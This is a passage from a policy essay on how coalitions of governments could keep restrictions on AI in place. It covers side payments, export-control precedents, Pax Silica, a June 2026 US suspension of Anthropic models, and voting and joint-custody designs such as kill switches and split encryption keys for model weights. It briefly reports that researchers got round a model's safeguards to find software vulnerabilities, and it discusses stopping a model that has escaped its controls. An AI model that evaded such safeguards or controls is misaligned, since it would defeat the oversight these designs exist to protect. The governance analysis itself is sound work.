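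The form of the payment matters as much as its size. Chips that a member can keep after expulsion raise the value of leaving by as much as the value of staying, so they give it no extra reason to comply. They may even make matters worse. In the earlier compute example, a member with 0.10 of the world's compute couldn't end the coalition's lead by joining the unrestricted side, but it could if its partners had given it chips amounting to another 0.02.

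Payments also depend on some members having value to spare. If all five members are alike and each needs another 0.7 a month, each must also pay the others 0.7, so nobody ends up with more to lose. It would suit them better for each member to put up a valuable deposit that it would forfeit for a breach. At the discount factor in the example, a deposit worth about 14 would deter a breach as much as the prospect of losing 0.7 a month forever. Chips in a data centre on a partner's territory might work as a deposit, if their owner kept earning from them while it complied.

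### Troops, machine tools and the ozone layer

Governments often pay for military help. *Buying Allies* (Henke, 2019) uses interviews with officials and hundreds of declassified documents to examine how organisers put together seven military operations, from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia. The states that most wanted an operation, which Henke calls pivotal states, paid others to take part. Some payments subsidised the deployment, while others were concessions on unrelated political matters. Henke finds that the states most likely to receive payments included those that lacked the resources to deploy and those that the organiser considered critical contributors.

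In the Vietnam War, the United States had to bargain with most of the allies that joined it, and the Philippines alone received $48 million, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. These precedents suggest that a coalition can buy participation. They are weaker evidence that it can buy compliance with AI restrictions, because the paying country can see whether troops have arrived but can't easily see whether a partner has switched off a model's safeguards.

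The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a closer parallel. The United States and its allies used it during the Cold War to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish its members, so the United States supplied the incentives. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that shipped strategic goods to the bloc could lose American aid, although presidents used the law's exceptions to continue the aid. In the 1980s, the United States also offered neutral countries that adopted similar controls, such as Switzerland, easier access to its technology.

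CoCom's best-known failure began in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The exporters got their licences by misdescribing the equipment. CoCom learned of the sale at the end of 1985, when an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to the committee. The affair became public in 1987.

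Congress responded the next year by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barring the American government from buying from their parent companies for the same period. Japan and Norway tightened their controls. The United States needed both countries as allies, so it punished the companies, which it could do without losing either ally, and didn't try to push either country out of CoCom.

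The sales also went undetected for about three years. In the base case of the compliance condition, a coalition that took that long to detect violations would have to pay each tempted member about 9.7 a month, nearly ten times the value of membership itself. Even a generous payment to the Japanese government might not have stopped the sales, because the company was deceiving the government.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined payments with exclusion. Barrett (1999) lists ozone protection among the problems that, in their simplest form, resemble a prisoner's dilemma or have aspects of one. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. From 1991, a fund financed by the richer members covered the agreed extra costs of developing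 countries. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. Both did, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it.

It is hard to say how much of this success the incentives explain. Manufacturers found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, so members gave up much less than a developer with a high safety tax would. The trade ban remained mostly a threat, because almost every country joined.

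Such a threat may not work where cooperation costs more. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments that restrict AI could similarly sign one agreement on chip exports and another on safeguards against biological weapons. A dispute over one wouldn't have to end the other, but a member would also lose less by breaking either.

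### Chips and model access as payment

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain of this kind for AI. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members. The benefits would compensate members for accepting the restrictions. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI models. O'Keefe bases this threat on the semiconductor supply chain, where the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value.

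O'Keefe lists possible benefits, including cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, help building local expertise, and cash. He warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country break the agreement "but still walk away with shared assets", such as chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Access to a model running in someone else's data centre carries less of this risk than chips or weights do, because the provider can end it in minutes.

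Access to a model, given as a side payment, can leave the recipient with some lasting capability, though less than if it had the weights. The recipient can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. American officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies.

A coalition that shares access to its models can also impose smaller penalties than expulsion. If it needs a member's compute too much to expel that member, it might still suspend the member's access to the newest model for three months. Suspension would hurt the coalition much less than expulsion, so the member has more reason to believe the threat. But a minor penalty can't deter a member that expects a breach to give it a decisive lead.

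Governments have already used access to chips to reward allies. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for the export of advanced AI chips, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration had signalled it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025. A country that had changed its policies to join the top group would have gained little from doing so.

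Exclusion works only if excluded countries can't get the same goods elsewhere. In December 2025, the United States launched a new technology partnership with its allies and, in the same week, announced that Nvidia could sell its advanced H200 chips to China. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticises the timing and describes the partners' confidence in Washington's continued commitment as "understandably low". Members have less reason to fear being shut out alongside a rival if that rival can still buy good chips.

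### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

That partnership, Pax Silica, is the closest existing thing to an American-led compute bloc. The State Department set it up to secure supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. By its second summit in June 2026, it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it better placed than other groups of its kind.

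On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, the supply-chain agreement mentioned earlier. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies from theft and hostile acquisition, and to protect the ports, power supplies and communications networks that AI supply chains need. They also resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed include one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience.

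The Pax Silica declaration concerns supply chains. It doesn't restrict the AI its members build, so a country can currently be a member in good standing while building AI with no safeguards. It also doesn't require members to pool compute, and it sets no penalty for breaking a promise. But it does create habits and channels of cooperation that a coalition with restricted AI could use, since partners that already work together to enforce export controls would find it easier to cut off a member that loosened its restrictions.

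China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose 29 founding countries include Russia and Pakistan. Beijing presents it as open to all. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings" when asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Sean Tseng reports. The organisation gives other countries a say in AI standards, and China separately offers them money and cheaper, openly available AI models. China has provided grants and loans for projects that involve AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to Business Standard.

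Kazakhstan has joined both the American group, Pax Silica, and the Chinese organisation. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a Pax Silica member, and Business Standard reports that the country's AI minister signed up as a founder of the Chinese organisation in Shanghai three weeks after visiting Washington to join Pax Silica. Kazakhstan has minerals needed for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. It has agreed a deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and Chinese investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to benefit from both sides. Singapore, which signed the San Francisco Declaration, says it is considering joining the Chinese organisation too.

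The State Department has warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. In terms of the transfer example, China's offers raise the members' outside options, and the United States is trying to lower them by making countries choose. Kazakhstan will be an early test. If it keeps its place in both groups, other members will learn that they can ignore the warning without being punished. If Washington expels it, the United States loses access to minerals and electricity it wanted, and China gains a more dependent partner.

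Dual membership would be more dangerous in a coalition with restricted AI, because a country that belonged to both sides could rent restricted American chips to developers from the unrestricted side. The US government already worries about something similar. Tseng reports that on the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

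### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers, including Americans, because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Older Claude models remained available.

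The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

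If a coalition wants to reward its members with model access, the episode makes its threat of exclusion more believable, because everyone saw Washington withdraw a model within hours, but weakens its promise of continued access. The June order was prompted by a fault in an American company's product and affected close allies as well as rivals, so no ally could have kept its access by behaving better. Deterrence needs both the threat and the promise, because a member has to expect that it will keep its access if it complies.

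The interruption did little harm because it lasted less than three weeks, about 5 percent of a year, and Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. Whether members expect it to happen again, especially in a crisis, matters more. Suppose a member needs a payment worth 0.7 a month to comply and expects the United States to suspend its access a fifth of the time, regardless of what the member does. Access then has to be worth about 0.88 a month while it is available to have the same effect. If the member expects to lose access just when a rival is catching up, the promise of access may be worth almost nothing to it.

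British commentators concluded that their country needed more of its own technology. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, compares Britain's dependence on American AI to its reliance on American support for its Trident nuclear missiles, but warns that Britain and other middle powers could be shut out of some technologies completely. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, a minister told the House of Lords that the government wanted to contribute technologies "that no one else can do without".

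Allies have some historical reason to think this would work. The United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* cites this precedent in discussing the suspension. A partner that followed Britain's example would build up compute outside the American pool, which would improve its outside option and make it harder to keep in a coalition.

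So far, though, allies have hedged instead of leaving. The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the suspension was still in force, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Allies may be staying because they have nothing better to switch to, even if they resent depending on American models.

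A coalition with restricted AI would also want the power to withdraw a model quickly if its safeguards failed, so an emergency suspension needn't be a betrayal. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts. A suspension would do much less damage to the promise of access if it followed published criteria and applied to Americans and foreigners alike. O'Keefe suggested in 2024 that members adopt procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful among them. After the suspension, an official from the United Arab Emirates similarly asked that trusted partners help set the controls.

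### When payments invite threats

Paying members to stay gives them a reason to threaten to leave. In the three-member example, the third member needs a payment of 1 to stay. But if its departure would break up the coalition, the other two would lose 3 between them, so it could demand almost 3. If the coalition could continue without it at a loss of only 0.5, the others would offer at most 0.5, which is less than the 1 it needs, and would let it leave.

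The members with the most power to demand payment are therefore those whose exit would end the coalition's lead. In the compute example, these were members that had more than about 11% of the world's compute and were willing to join the rivals. A country such as the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, could have similar leverage with hardly any data centres. This fits Henke's finding that organisers tend to pay the contributors they consider critical. A coalition may thus spend most of its money on strong members while weaker ones bear the safety tax without help.

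Members also have reason to exaggerate their outside options, because their partners can't see what a rival has offered them. The true outside options in the example were 3, 2 and 2. If each member overstates its own by 1, the claims are 4, 3 and 3, the figures at which no set of payments can keep everyone in the coalition. The negotiators might then give up on a coalition that all three would have been better off keeping.

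A member could also take steps towards carrying out its threat, such as negotiating openly with the rival organisation or preparing to train an unrestricted model, so that its partners would pay it to stop. These steps would bring it closer to a breach. If the payments were generous enough, countries that had never planned to build dangerous AI might pretend that they did.

The Montreal Protocol's fund offers a partial answer to members who threaten to leave unless they are paid more, because it paid for agreed extra costs and not for a promise to stay. A coalition could likewise pay for things that inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used by safety classifiers, the cost of inspections and the chips left idle during an agreed pause. Every member would get the same rate, and a threat to leave wouldn't raise it.

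But in the three-member example, the third member has a better offer elsewhere and isn't asking for help with its costs, so a formula that covers only costs may not be enough to keep it. Its partners could then make an exception, which would encourage the other members to look for better offers too, or they could keep to the formula and lose the third member.

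## Shared command over compute and models

Inspections and side payments give a member reasons not to loosen its restrictions, but it can still do so. Under shared command, no member could change the restrictions or run the pooled systems alone, so a member that wanted looser restrictions would have to persuade its partners first. Governments have rarely given up that much control over anything important to their security, and most plans for joint AI projects would have them give up much less.

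### Three degrees of integration

The loosest arrangement is a set of common rules, under which each member trains and runs models on its own chips.

Members could also build a shared facility from which each can withdraw what it contributed. For instance, countries might send chips to a joint data centre but still own them. The same restrictions would apply to every chip there, so a member that wanted looser restrictions would have to remove its chips first.

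Under joint custody, no member can act alone. The members might encrypt a model's weights and each hold part of the key, so that the model runs only if enough of them agree.

| | Common rules | Shared facility | Joint custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can loosen the restrictions | Any member, on its own systems | The managers, or a member that takes its part home | Only the required number of members, acting together |
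| Who can stop the system | Each member, but only its own | The managers; a member can only remove its part | Depends on the design; possibly any one member |
| What a departing member takes | Its chips, models and staff | Its chips, and perhaps a copy of the shared model | What its staff have learned |

Joint custody also makes a member's exit less damaging. In the earlier compute example, a member with 0.15 of the world's compute ended the coalition's lead by joining the unrestricted side. If that member's chips had been in a partner's territory and stayed there, its departure would have changed neither side's strength. If the member had recovered half of them, the coalition would still have led by about 0.44 to 0.375. But a government will hesitate to send its chips abroad because it could lose them if it left.

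### Voting on the restrictions

Suppose each of five members independently favours loosening the restrictions with a probability of 0.3. If any member can loosen them alone, the restrictions survive only if all five want to keep them. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance that the restrictions are loosened is 83 percent. If loosening requires a majority, that chance drops to 16 percent, and if it requires all five members, to 0.2 percent.

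But a threat that frightens one member will probably frighten the others too. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a crisis, such as a breakthrough by the rival, and each member favours loosening with a probability of 0.9 in a crisis and 0.1 otherwise. Each member's overall probability of favouring loosening is still 0.3.

| Votes needed to loosen | Members decide independently | Members face a common threat | During the crisis itself |
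|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 56% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 16% | 25% | 99% |
| Four | 3% | 23% | 92% |
| Five | 0.2% | 15% | 59% |

Unanimity is still the safest rule, but the restrictions are now about sixty times as likely to fall under it. Voting rules protect well against one member's temptation but much less well against a fear that all members share. Adding a sixth member that reacts like the others lowers the chance that the restrictions fall only from 15 percent to 13. Replacing one of the five with a member whose probability stays at 0.3 even in a crisis lowers it to 5 percent. A coalition that wants its restrictions to last therefore has reason to include a country that is less afraid of the rival, even if that country is an awkward partner in other ways.

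Unanimity is also slow. Suppose each government takes ten days on average to decide, and has the same chance of deciding each day however long it has already taken. The first of five governments decides after two days on average, the third after about eight and the last after about 23. That delay may be welcome when members are deciding whether to loosen the restrictions, but it could be disastrous when they need to shut down a model that has escaped its controls.

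The members could use a different rule for stopping the system. If each recognises an emergency with a probability of 0.8, a rule requiring all five to agree would stop the system in only 33 percent of emergencies. If any one member may stop the system, it almost always stops in time, but it also stops needlessly, and each needless halt reduces the coalition's lead. If each member has a 5 percent chance of calling a needless halt in a given month, the coalition would have at least one in 23 percent of months. Requiring two members to agree cuts that to about 2 percent and still stops the system in 99 percent of emergencies.

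*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a similar distinction for a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. A board could make lower-risk, reversible decisions by simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by a larger majority. The board would have to approve each training run that passes a new compute threshold and the use of the resulting model for research inside the project.

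Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body can quickly decide to tighten or loosen the limits, but any member of the Executive Council can veto the decision. The United States or China could therefore block a loosening, but either could also block a new limit that became necessary because algorithms had improved.

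### What allies have shared in war

NATO's force in Afghanistan had a common command, but governments kept control over what their own troops could do. In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald find that these national restrictions, or caveats, made the alliance less effective and caused resentment within it.

*NATO in Afghanistan*, a later book by the same two authors, draws on more than 250 interviews with senior officials and traces the caveats to domestic politics. Presidents and single-party governments, as in the United States and Britain, worked under different constraints from coalition governments, as in Germany and the Netherlands. An AI coalition could therefore face the same problem even if its members agreed about the rival. A parliament might forbid the use of its country's chips for military work. If that country had 15% of the world's compute, the coalition would be as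 weak in military work as if the country had turned neutral.

In a policy brief, Saideman (2009) described the caveats as a sign of profound differences over the use of force. He thought they made it unlikely that NATO would agree on another mission outside its area in the near to medium term. NATO took on such a mission in Libya in 2011, although many members stayed out of the air strikes. Allies can evidently keep working together while reserving the right to refuse particular tasks.

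A caveat is a national limit on what the alliance wants to do, so it differs from loosening, which removes a limit that the alliance wants to keep. For safety, a coalition could let each member add restrictions to its own contribution but forbid any member to go below the common minimum.

NATO's dual-key nuclear weapons came closer to joint custody. From the late 1950s, the United States stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. The ally operated the missile or aircraft, the Americans kept custody of the warhead, and neither could use the weapon without the other. For the Thor missiles in Britain, a British officer and an American officer each had a physical key. The United States later fitted coded locks to its weapons in Europe, partly because it worried that someone might seize them.

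This was a unanimity rule with two members. If each side independently had a 30 percent chance of favouring use, both would favour it only 9 percent of the time. But the rule restrained the United States less, because it had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use without anyone else's consent. A coalition member with a lot of compute outside the shared pool would likewise be less restrained.

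In the early 1960s, American officials proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of about 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, which several allies would own, pay for and crew together. They hoped to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. But the United States intended to keep a veto over firing, so its allies would have paid for missiles they couldn't use without American consent. France opposed the plan, Britain offered an alternative, and President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964.

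The dual-key weapons probably lasted because they cost the allies little and gave them a veto over weapons on their own soil. The Multilateral Force would have required them to contribute money and given them less in return. A joint AI project with a similar American veto would have to offer its partners something else, such as guaranteed access to the models.

### Designs for a joint AI project

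*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised design. One highly secure facility would develop advanced AI, and the consortium's members would ban such development everywhere else. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but too few to keep up on their own with the United States and China.

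Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the American government, its allies and AI companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also puts the United States in the lead, but gives its allies some control over the models.

| Proposal | Members | Custody | Voting | Leaving |
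|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Open to all states | One facility in a neutral country | No rules set | No rules set |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers | A few core facilities, plus national computing centres | Member oversight of largely independent managers; no voting rules | No rules set |
| Belfield | The United States, allies and companies | Data centres in the United States, under American security | The United States decides after consulting | Allies can withdraw |
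| Forethought | Nine founders; others can buy in | Half the compute in the United States, half in other founding countries; encrypted weights, split among founders | Two thirds of votes and of founders for major decisions | No exit clause |

Belfield considers deciding by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by contribution. He expects each to risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thinks it would more likely keep the decision for itself. Allies could object or leave. But with the data centres on American soil, a departing ally could withdraw only its future money, researchers and supplies. That would do little to stop a model that already existed.

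In the same work, Belfield discusses chips that begin a large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. He calls this "akin to distributing a veto". These chips would give allies the say that they lack under his partnership.

Forethought's rules are more protective on paper. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the principles it follows, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The eight other founders would have 15 percent between them, so they and the United States would together have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision if every other voter objected.

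The equity figures could also give the United States a two-thirds majority on its own. Companies can't vote, but they may buy the 23 percent of shares on offer to later members. If they bought all of it, and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. Only the requirement that the founders agree would then prevent it from loosening the restrictions alone. Forethought's draft treaty omits that requirement. This may well be an oversight in what its author presents as unfinished work, but a real treaty with the same omission would let one member loosen the restrictions.

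Forethought based its plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite network in the 1960s. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes but needed another 12.5 percentage points for fourteen kinds of important decision, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025). On some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so European members could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

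The United States has accepted limits on its own vote when it wanted partners badly enough. In 1973, it agreed to a cap of 40 percent in Intelsat. But AI has much greater military value than communications satellites, so the United States may be less willing to accept such a limit again. A deadline like Intelsat's would also work poorly for AI restrictions, because a member that wanted to loosen them would only have to wait 60 days. The coalition could instead keep the restrictions in place until enough members agree to change them.

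Under a design based on multi-sovereign deterrence, a central body would control most of the compute, but a minority of the member states, perhaps 30 percent, could switch it off remotely. In a five-member coalition, that would take two members, as in the emergency rule above. States would also keep the option of attacking the data centres as a last resort. This might deter whoever ran the central body from abusing it, but it would make a misunderstanding between members far more dangerous.

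### Whether middle powers could manage without the United States

In a project without the United States or China, probably no member would have a majority of the compute, so each would depend on the others' votes. But such a project would start far behind both countries. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the six G7 members other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, about a third of China's stock and 7 percent of the American stock.

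The European Union plans five large sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip only matched an H100, the sites would raise the 79,000 about sevenfold in two years, while the world's stock would grow about elevenfold at its recent rate. Newer chips are more powerful than H100s, so this comparison slightly understates Europe's growth, but the plan still seems more likely to help Europe keep pace than catch up.

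Money is another difficulty. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading group of linked AI chips will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028 and a leading training run $6.6 billion. The EU has committed more than €20 billion, roughly enough for one such group. The projections may be too low, since Belfield expects a leading group to cost $10 billion to $100 billion by then.

Their case is stronger on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left their home countries for American companies, and a joint project would have to persuade them to return.

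They don't think the project has to match American spending. It could concentrate on new algorithms and on reliable AI for industries where errors are unacceptable. Even a model somewhat behind the best could protect members from losing access to foreign systems. But that wouldn't be enough for a coalition that has to stay ahead of an unrestricted rival. By the simple formula and Epoch AI's estimates, a coalition that pooled all the chips of every country except the United States and China could stay ahead of China, but not the United States, with a safety tax of up to about 0.44.

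Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that no middle power on its own can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency", a more modest aim than leadership. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, treats pooling as one of several strategies. The right choice depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, countries can use the alternatives and need a joint model less. If progress is fast and the gap is large, a pool with limited money may never catch up.

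Winter-Levy and his colleagues find that controlling an essential part of the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider. They also note that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June 2026 suspension.

Middle powers could bargain for a share of control over an American AI project by threatening to start a joint one of their own. Belfield thinks such a project could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he doubts that the threat is fully credible, because the East Asian countries rely on the United States for their defence. The joint project would also start with American-designed chips, so Washington could slow it by withholding new ones.

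### Whether the host could seize the facility

The government that controls the territory where a joint data centre is built could take it over. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the programme in the United States that built the first atomic bomb. According to Belfield, the two countries had no part in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

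Hausenloy and colleagues propose putting the facility in a neutral country and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A small host would have fewer resources to exploit a stolen model but would find it harder to protect the site from a great power. Forethought instead accepts that half the compute will be in the United States and tries to make seizing it pointless. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the model weights without the cooperation of two thirds of the founders.

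How well kill switches deter a host depends on what the host could gain from a seizure. Suppose continued membership is worth 4 to the host, a successful seizure 10 and a failed one nothing. The host has no reason to try if the switches have more than a 60 percent chance of working. If seizing the model would give the host a decisive lead worth 40, the switches need more than a 90 percent chance of working. A project therefore needs better protection from its host as the project becomes more successful.

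Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because the chips normally have to work with decrypted weights while the model runs. A host that controls the building might therefore be able to copy them. Forethought says its plan depends on the technology being feasible. Under the plan's rule, six of the nine founders could also unlock the weights without the United States, even though they couldn't win a vote to do so. If they had their own compute, they could then run the model without American consent.

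Spreading the computing over several countries would leave less for any one host to seize, but could slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. If all the coalition's work slowed by that much, its strength in the earlier example would fall from 0.49 to between 0.21 and 0.29, below the rival's 0.30. The experiment used a model far smaller than today's leading ones, and members could run unconnected jobs at each site without much loss. Even so, the coalition could lose its lead over the rival by protecting itself against the host.

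### Compute outside the pool

Joint custody restricts only what the members put into the pool. Suppose the United States committed compute equal to 10 percent of the world's stock and its partners matched that. By Epoch AI's estimate of the US share, the country would still have about 62 percent of the world's stock outside the pool, three times as much as the whole pool. It could keep every promise about the joint models and use its remaining compute to build unrestricted ones.

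Most joint-project designs therefore ban outside training, and the ban requires the kind of inspections discussed earlier. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run outside the consortium, while Forethought's draft treaty requires approval only above 10²⁷. The largest runs in late 2025 used about half of Forethought's limit. A member with 64,000 H100s, working at half their theoretical speed, could train a model just below that limit in a year without approval. Forethought would let the organisation change the limit later, but a coalition that wanted real shared command would probably have to lower it at the start.

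A training limit also leaves members free to remove the safeguards from models they already have, or to run many more copies of them. Joint custody of new models would do little to prevent this unless members also put their strongest existing models under it.

### Whether a joint project concentrates too much power

A single project has an advantage if any developer's AI can cause a catastrophe, because the risks of separate projects add up. One project with a 96 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be safer than five developers with a 99 percent chance each, provided the five really stopped. But a single project would be less likely to try several approaches to safety. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow safety research and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative.

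The more serious objection is that whoever controlled the only advanced AI could dominate everyone else. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* leaves this risk outside its scope. Forethought considers it one of the main doubts about an international project, but argues that a project run by several democracies is safer than one run by a single democracy, because each has reason to fear the others and demand limits on their power. Belfield thinks a joint project would make it harder for one leader to plan a surprise attack in secret. He judges an allied project less prone to misuse than a private or purely American one, but also the least feasible of the three.

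This protection depends on the governments staying independent of one another. If similar political movements came to power in several of them, their leaders might agree to abuses that each would once have blocked, just as a common threat could lead all five members in the voting example to loosen the restrictions. Joint custody could also make an abuse harder to reverse, because no outside competitor would have AI strong enough to resist it.

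People in countries without a vote would have even less protection. Forethought proposes offering countries that stop training frontier models a share of the profits, limited access to the project's models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. But only the founders would have the kill switches, so the other countries would have no comparable way to enforce that promise.
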